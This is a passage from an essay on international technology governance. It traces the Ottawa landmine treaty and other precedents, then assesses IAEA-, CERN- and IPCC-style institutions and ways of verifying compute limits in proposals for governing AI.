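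Axworthy's deadline made it harder for opponents to delay the talks, and his choice of forum took away their veto. Only governments that supported the aim of a total ban could take full part in the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997. If consensus failed there, two-thirds of the participants could adopt a text. The United States joined late and asked for several changes, including an exception for South Korea, where American forces relied on mines to slow any North Korean attack. The other participants refused, because an exception for one country would have encouraged more countries to ask for their own. According to Peace Magazine, China stayed away, and Russia, India and Pakistan only observed.

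In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. It bans the production, use, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and obliges members to destroy their stocks and clear mined land. Canada had finished destroying its own stockpile the month before. An American official said that the United States would be "in a position to sign" if it found alternatives for Korea and for a weapon system that combined anti-tank and anti-personnel mines, according to Arms Control Today's *122 States Sign Ottawa Landmine Treaty*.

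Canada shares the credit with campaign groups. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of private groups, had spent years documenting injuries to civilians and pressing governments to act. It shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with its coordinator, Jody Williams. The Red Cross also campaigned. But Canada could invite governments to sign a treaty, which these groups could not do.

### What changed, inside the treaty and outside it

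The members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and the survey now lists 12 non-members that make them or have not ruled out doing so. Of those 12, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing them. Some of the former producers might have stopped without a treaty, because armies had less use for such mines or found better weapons.

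American policy moved towards the ban for many years, even though the United States never joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the United States made no new landmines, used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and spent more than any other country on clearance. The Obama administration said in 2014 that it was looking for a way to join eventually (DoD News, 2014). In 2022 the Biden administration aligned its policy on using mines outside Korea with the treaty's main provisions (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Antipersonnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2022).

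Some of this restraint cannot be an effect of the treaty, because the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, four years before Canada's invitation. But public opinion and allies that had given up the weapon probably made it harder for later presidents to go back.

The restraint was also easy to reverse. In late 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine. In December 2025 a Department of War memorandum (2025) ended the geographic limits on American use and let regional commanders authorise it. American forces still may not use mines that remain dangerous indefinitely, and every mine must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days, but the treaty makes no exception for self-destructing mines. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes evidence from the 2026 Landmine Monitor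 that American forces may have scattered anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty does not ban, in Iran in March 2026. The report treats this evidence as unconfirmed.

Russia has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia. Poland now plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to make one million from 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Ukraine remains a member but said in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow this.

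The treaty has 162 members left, including Lebanon, which joined during the same period. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, based on figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Much of the harm therefore occurs in countries that the treaty does not bind. This does not prove that membership prevents injuries, since both countries have had long civil wars, and armed groups in member states also lay mines.

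### Why some leaders followed

Countries had more to lose by staying out of the radio and mobile telephone agreements as more countries joined, because ships needed to reach stations in other countries, and telephone companies wanted cheap equipment and customers who could use their phones abroad. A country that stays out of the landmine treaty loses some reputation, but its soldiers can still use mines no matter how many other states have given them up.

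| Case | What outsiders lost | Founding group | What the rule still needed from the leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Reliable contact with other countries' ships and stations | About 30 states, including most large maritime countries | Access to Marconi's stations |
| GSM | A wider choice of equipment, and use of phones abroad | Operators in 13 European countries | Some American patents, but no American networks |
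| Deep seabed | Undisputed rights to a mining site | Mostly developing countries | Money, technology and companies willing to mine |
| Landmines | Some reputation | 122 signatories of very different sizes | Restraint from hostile neighbours |

The size of the founders' market mattered more than the number of founders. Thirteen European countries could order enough telephones to make an industry invest, but the 60 countries that ratified the seabed convention could not supply a mining industry or easily pay for the Authority. This supports the view that resources decide the outcome, although they need not belong to the technological leader. The number of countries mattered more for landmines, because each government could destroy its own mines without help.

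A rule that works in one region without the leading powers may fail in another. Mexico and South Africa benefit from the landmine ban even if Russia ignores it, because Russia is unlikely to invade them. By joining, Finland gave up a weapon that it might need against its neighbour Russia, which had kept it. Finland left the treaty after that risk grew.

Leaders also found it easier to accept a rule that let them keep profiting from their lead. Marconi could still lease its sets after 1912, and Motorola could sell GSM phones. The 1982 seabed rules, by contrast, would have made companies share the technology that put them ahead, and the landmine treaty required armies to stop using a weapon altogether.

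Weakening rules to attract leading countries has had mixed results. Britain got exemptions in 1906, joined, and accepted wider duties six years later. The seabed negotiators rewrote their rules and won over Germany, Japan, France and Britain, but not the United States, because American ratification also requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Even if the landmine negotiators had granted an exception for Korea, the United States might therefore not have ratified their treaty. The other countries would then have been left with a weaker treaty, as the members of the Council of Europe's AI convention are now.

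Members of the landmine treaty gave other countries more warning of a policy change than the United States did, which had only restrained itself informally. The United States changed its landmine policy with a memorandum that took effect immediately. The five European states that withdrew from the treaty had to give six months' notice, and their parliaments debated the decision first. A member at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the fighting ends, which is why Ukraine tried to suspend the treaty instead. The other members could tell Ukraine that it was breaking its obligations, but they could not make it stop.

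## Do the earlier cases apply to AI?

Many proposals for governing AI are modeled on an existing institution, most often the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the physics laboratory CERN or the UN's climate panel. A copy is likely to work only if AI shares the features that allowed the original to succeed. The seven technologies in the last two sections give some idea of what those features are.

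### The seven cases compared

| Field | Who had the lead | Who built the institution | What it offered | Did the leader join? | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | United States, later both superpowers | United States, after its stricter Baruch Plan failed | Civilian technology and, later, neighbours' promises not to build bombs | Yes, on terms that left its weapons alone | The IAEA inspects civilian plants in most countries |
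| Communications satellites | United States | United States | Calls and television between continents | Founder | Members reduced American control; INTELSAT became a private company in 2001 |
| Internet names | United States | United States | One system of addresses that works everywhere | Founder | Washington gave up its special role in 2016 |
| Radio | Marconi's British company | Germany | Contact with any ship or station | Yes, after Britain won exemptions | Marconi dropped its refusal to serve rivals by 1912 |
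| Mobile telephony | Nobody clearly | European operators | Cheaper equipment and use of phones abroad | Large American operators adopted the standard later | Most of the world used it by 2007 |
| Deep seabed | Companies from the United States and its allies | Developing countries, on Malta's proposal | Legal rights to mining sites and a share of the proceeds | Most allies did, the United States did not | No commercial mining yet; Washington is licensing separately |
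| Landmines | United States, Russia and China, as military powers | Canada, with other states and campaigners | Other states' restraint and a better reputation | No | 162 members, after five European states left |

Leading countries or companies took part in all four communications systems: satellites, internet names, radio and mobile telephony. Each new member made these systems more useful to existing members, including the leader. In the other fields, the institutions mainly asked states to give something up or share it. The United States stayed out of the seabed and landmine treaties and joined the IAEA only on modest terms.

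It mattered less who founded the institution, since Marconi and the American telephone companies adopted rules that others had started.

AI rules could resemble either kind of case. A shared safety test would be like the communications systems, since a developer that passed it once could sell in every country that recognised the result. A limit on training dangerous models would require the leaders to give something up. The earlier cases are therefore more encouraging for common standards than for common limits.

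### What seven cases cannot prove

Seven cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because people remember the institutions that survived. In 1948 more than 50 governments signed a charter for an International Trade Organization, but it never took effect because the US Congress didn't approve it. A 1979 agreement declared the Moon the common heritage of mankind, but none of the three countries that have launched people into space has ratified it. A full list of failures might include many with skilled brokers, firm deadlines and generous offers, in which case these factors explain less about the successes than they seem to.

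The four communications cases also cannot show whether the leader joined because members gained from connecting to each other or because it could keep profiting from its lead, since both were true in every case. In nuclear energy only the second was true. The IAEA did not connect its members to each other, but the United States still joined and went on selling reactors. The seabed case suggests that profit is not enough, because the Senate did not approve that treaty even after it was changed in 1994 to favour mining companies.

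*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several warn that nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened otherwise. Critics of the comparison add that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without supplying a model to copy. It can provide concepts such as deterrence, examples of mistakes to avoid, or evidence that governments once took radical ideas seriously.

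That is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, because similarities and differences both count as lessons. Anyone who uses the analogy to justify a particular institution needs to show that AI has the features the original institution depended on.

### Private owners, speed and copying

Private companies hold the lead in AI, as Marconi did in radio. Germany could organise governments against Marconi because his stations stood on many coasts, and each government could regulate the stations on its own coast. Most frontier AI developers are in the United States, so other governments have less power over them.

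*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sees private ownership as an opportunity. It argues that private governance organisations work across borders more easily than governments do, and that the United States should develop domestic rules that other countries could adopt later. The spread of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates supports the point about borders, but the certificates are voluntary and do not cover model safety.

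AI also changes faster than most governments negotiate. The radio rules took nine years to win general acceptance, and the law of the sea convention came fifteen years after Malta's proposal. The landmine treaty took only fourteen months from Canada's invitation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 10,000 times as much computing as GPT-2, and that another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030. Over the seven years from GPT-4's release, that would mean multiplying the computing used by about 3.7 each year. At that rate, the largest training run would grow more than fourfold even in the fourteen months the landmine treaty took.

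A treaty that fixed a computing threshold could therefore be out of date before it took effect. Negotiators could let a technical body set and update the threshold, much as governments revise the international Radio Regulations every few years without rewriting the underlying treaty. This would help settle details, but not a disagreement about whether to limit AI at all.

Trained models are also easy to copy. A state that wants a second bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, but anyone who has a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost. Building a new frontier model is much harder. According to Belfield, each of the goods that nuclear suppliers jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling who trains a frontier model than who uses it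 after its release.

### Can governments verify compliance?

Governments are unlikely to accept burdensome limits if they can't check whether others obey them. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable method exists for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what a model can do by examining its internal workings, but their results are not yet conclusive enough for all experts to accept.

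Most proposals would therefore monitor the chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, compared eight proposals for international agreements. They think inspectors could already keep known data centres within the rules, if necessary by shutting them down. They also think governments could track new chips from the factory, because so few companies make them.

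Chips that are already hidden are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner but located the data centres of only 15%, though it looked only for large sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 of these chips today and better algorithms reduce this to 1,000, the data centre would need only about 1 megawatt, and satellites might miss it.

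If governments tracked all new chips, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Each year without tracking adds to the chips they would have to find. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, so some researchers also want to restrict AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries comply with such restrictions.

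*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well governments could verify different kinds of agreement. Its assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, it assumes that developers could train large models across many small data centres.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
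| Share chips or knowledge of risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

These are expert judgements, not the results of trials. The main obstacle is secrecy, because a developer has to prove what it did without revealing its model or data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes one possible solution:

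1. During training, the developer's chips produce cryptographic commitments, codes that identify the data without revealing them.
2. The developer later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both governments oversee.
3. Software there checks the data against the codes and runs the other government's tests.
4. Both sides see the results, but the inspectors do not see the model and the developer does not see the tests, so it cannot train the model to pass them.

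Governments do not yet have a system like this that they could trust with state secrets. OpenMined, a non-profit, has used existing technology to demonstrate a simpler version with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Harack thinks this version is probably good enough for commercial models but might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, is similarly cautious. It describes six verification methods: security features in chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Governments would need little preparation to start using the three that rely on people, but a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until engineers have developed and tested them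 further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections can often replace missing technology. This would require the United States and China to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres, which neither has publicly offered to do.

### Benefits and restraint

Belfield proposes a bargain like the one in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which countries accept controls in return for access to technology. Only countries with certified safety rules could import the most advanced chips. But the IAEA had little to offer while governments could get reactors directly from the United States, which now makes separate deals over chips and models in much the same way. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that states and groups of suppliers, not the IAEA, run nuclear export controls. An AI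 agency would likewise depend on the chip-producing countries to withhold chips.

Access to chips would also be a weak incentive for the United States, which already has them. It would need another reason to join, such as assurance about what China is doing.

Some rules are useful even if only one country adopts them. Clearing landmines protects a country's own farmers, and requiring tests before an AI model's release protects its own users. But Baker and colleagues warn that a country that alone accepts a limit on how capable models may become could fall behind its rivals without reducing the danger much, because an uncontrolled system built elsewhere could still harm it.

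*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as perhaps the closest precedent for limits of this kind. The treaty had detailed verification and a 15-year term, and either country could leave at six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. An exit clause makes it easier for governments to accept limits on a technology that nobody can predict, but it also lets them leave just when the limits start to matter. Governments may not even follow the exit procedure. Russia suspended its participation in a successor treaty in 2023, three years before that treaty was due to expire.

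The superpowers negotiated such treaties after each had become vulnerable to the other's weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make their competition stable. The channel between the United States and China for AI incidents could help them develop that understanding, but it doesn't limit either country's AI.

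### The designs of 2023

Researchers published many designs for international AI institutions in 2023. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho and colleagues, described four: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access to advanced AI, and a joint research project on safety. Governments have since created versions of the expert commission, and WAICO offers poorer countries some training and technology. No international organisation yet has the power to monitor frontier developers.

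The same year, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues) proposed that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies. Other countries would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling chips to those countries. The United States uses a similar incentive when it offers advanced models to "trusted partners", but it sets the conditions and does not have to meet them itself.

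The proposal by Trager and colleagues borrowed from the Financial Action Task Force, in which governments review each other's anti-money-laundering rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests the same model could coordinate national rules on AI computing, such as identity checks on cloud customers, without a formal treaty. That might suit an American government that wants each country to make its own laws. But much of the task force's influence comes from banks being wary of countries on its lists, and few companies could treat the United States that way.

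Researchers have since paid more attention to whether anyone could enforce these designs. Trager's group, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, now works on verification and on how to share the benefits of AI.

### An IAEA for AI

The Nordic appeal of September 2026 did not specify the form of its proposed institution, but Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, likened it to the IAEA. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea because of the UN's involvement. Støre hoped that the G7 and G20 would take up the idea, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

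Morten Goodwin, a Norwegian professor, objected that the appeal had no real power (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). He is right, but Ireland's first proposals on nuclear weapons had no power either.

Belfield answers three common criticisms of an IAEA for AI:

- Governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. Belfield replies that tests of new models will provide evidence.
- AI is software, so inspectors have nothing physical to examine. The reply is that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres full of scarce chips.
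- The IAEA itself has failed. Belfield says most assessments consider it successful, and 178 of the UN's 193 members belong to it.

The criticism about software is the most serious. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no equivalent of the nuclear material that IAEA inspectors count, so an AI agency modeled on the IAEA could have its structure without its source of knowledge. Counting chips is a partial substitute. But the same number of chips will probably be able to train a more capable model in ten years, while a kilogram of enriched uranium will be about as dangerous as it is now. An AI agency would therefore have to keep changing what it counted.

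The IAEA has had difficulties even though it has nuclear material to count. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the IAEA uncovered Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991 partly thanks to intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and that North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003. The Security Council's permanent members can also protect themselves and their allies from punishment. Another proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), recommends the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system as a model of clear rules. But the United States blocked appointments to its appeals body until the body could no longer hear new cases in December 2019.

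A more modest approach is to copy some of the IAEA's methods. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 of them and discussed three in detail. A public database of news, research and shipping records about AI was highly feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers were moderately feasible. Compulsory inventories of the hardware in each data centre were the least feasible because, unlike the other two, they would need an international body with the power to demand them.

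### A CERN for AI

European countries founded CERN because they were behind the United States in physics. After the Second World War, American laboratories had the most powerful particle accelerators, and many European physicists left to work there. No European country could easily afford a comparable machine by itself. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint laboratory in 1949, and an American, Isidor Rabi, helped win UNESCO's support for the idea the following year. Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and it took effect in September 1954.

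CERN's founders chose Geneva partly because Switzerland was neutral, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’*. Each member had one vote and paid according to its national income. The convention excluded military work and required CERN to make its results public. American scientists shared a new technique for focusing particle beams, which let CERN plan a much more powerful accelerator. The machine started in 1959 and was briefly the most powerful in the world.

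CERN gave its members equipment they could not have afforded alone and gave their scientists a reason to stay in Europe. After Congress cancelled a larger American accelerator in 1993, the United States agreed to contribute $531 million to CERN's Large Hadron Collider, although it never became a member. CERN made Europe a leader in particle physics, but it did not regulate how other countries used its discoveries.

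When European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced plans for AI gigafactories in February 2025, she said she wanted to repeat CERN's success. Unlike CERN, however, the gigafactories will be run by private consortia, which will sell much of the computing power. The Commission began selecting operators in July 2026 for up to seven sites, with the first due to open in mid-2028. It had only about €1 billion of its planned €5 billion contribution available, according to Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*. Switzerland, CERN's host, may not be able to take part because it is outside the EU.

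A project launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 is closer to the original. France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg plan a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative, which other states can join. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, private partners have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of processor time a year. That would run about 11,400 processors continuously, which is less than 0.1% of the world's frontier AI chips.

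A common objection is that CERN had no commercial rivals, while a public AI laboratory would compete with companies that can spend far more on chips and salaries. The founders of the European AI laboratory avoid part of this problem by choosing research that is too expensive for a university team and too far from the market for most investors, such as models that predict physical events. This is a sensible use of limited money, but it gives them little say over the frontier models that other governments worry about. They have not decided how openly the laboratory will publish its models, although openness was central to CERN.

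RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) found that people who call for a CERN for AI disagree about what it should do, and identified five concepts. Supporters of the idea can answer that an agreement to share a laboratory is among the easiest to carry out, because members can see what happens to the resources they pool and do not need the United States or China to join.

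### An IPCC for AI

Two UN bodies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Scientists write its long reports, and experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from member governments then meet for about a week to approve the short summary for policymakers line by line. The delegates decide by consensus, and the scientists are present to make sure the wording matches the evidence.

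Government approval of an IPCC summary makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later, but it takes time and gives every government a chance to weaken the text. The IPCC's sixth full assessment ran from 2015 to 2023. In 2014, governments removed charts comparing emissions by countries' income from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report. Approval also does not guarantee support. In December 2018, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report at UN climate talks, two months after governments approved its summary.

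An assessment of AI that took eight years would describe systems no longer in use. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024), Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued that no single body could provide everything governments need. They recommended that the UN run a broad process and that independent scientists lead a separate report on advanced AI.

Governments have done roughly this with the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report, neither of which needs line-by-line approval. The UN panel published a brief on AI safety and the loss of human control in September 2026, seven months after the vote on its members, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

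Both bodies work faster than the IPCC but lack its main political advantage. They also depend on companies for much of their evidence. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide themselves, but the panel can see an unreleased model only if its developer shows it to them. When the brief came out, António Guterres encouraged experts from frontier developers and AI safety institutes to work with the panel.
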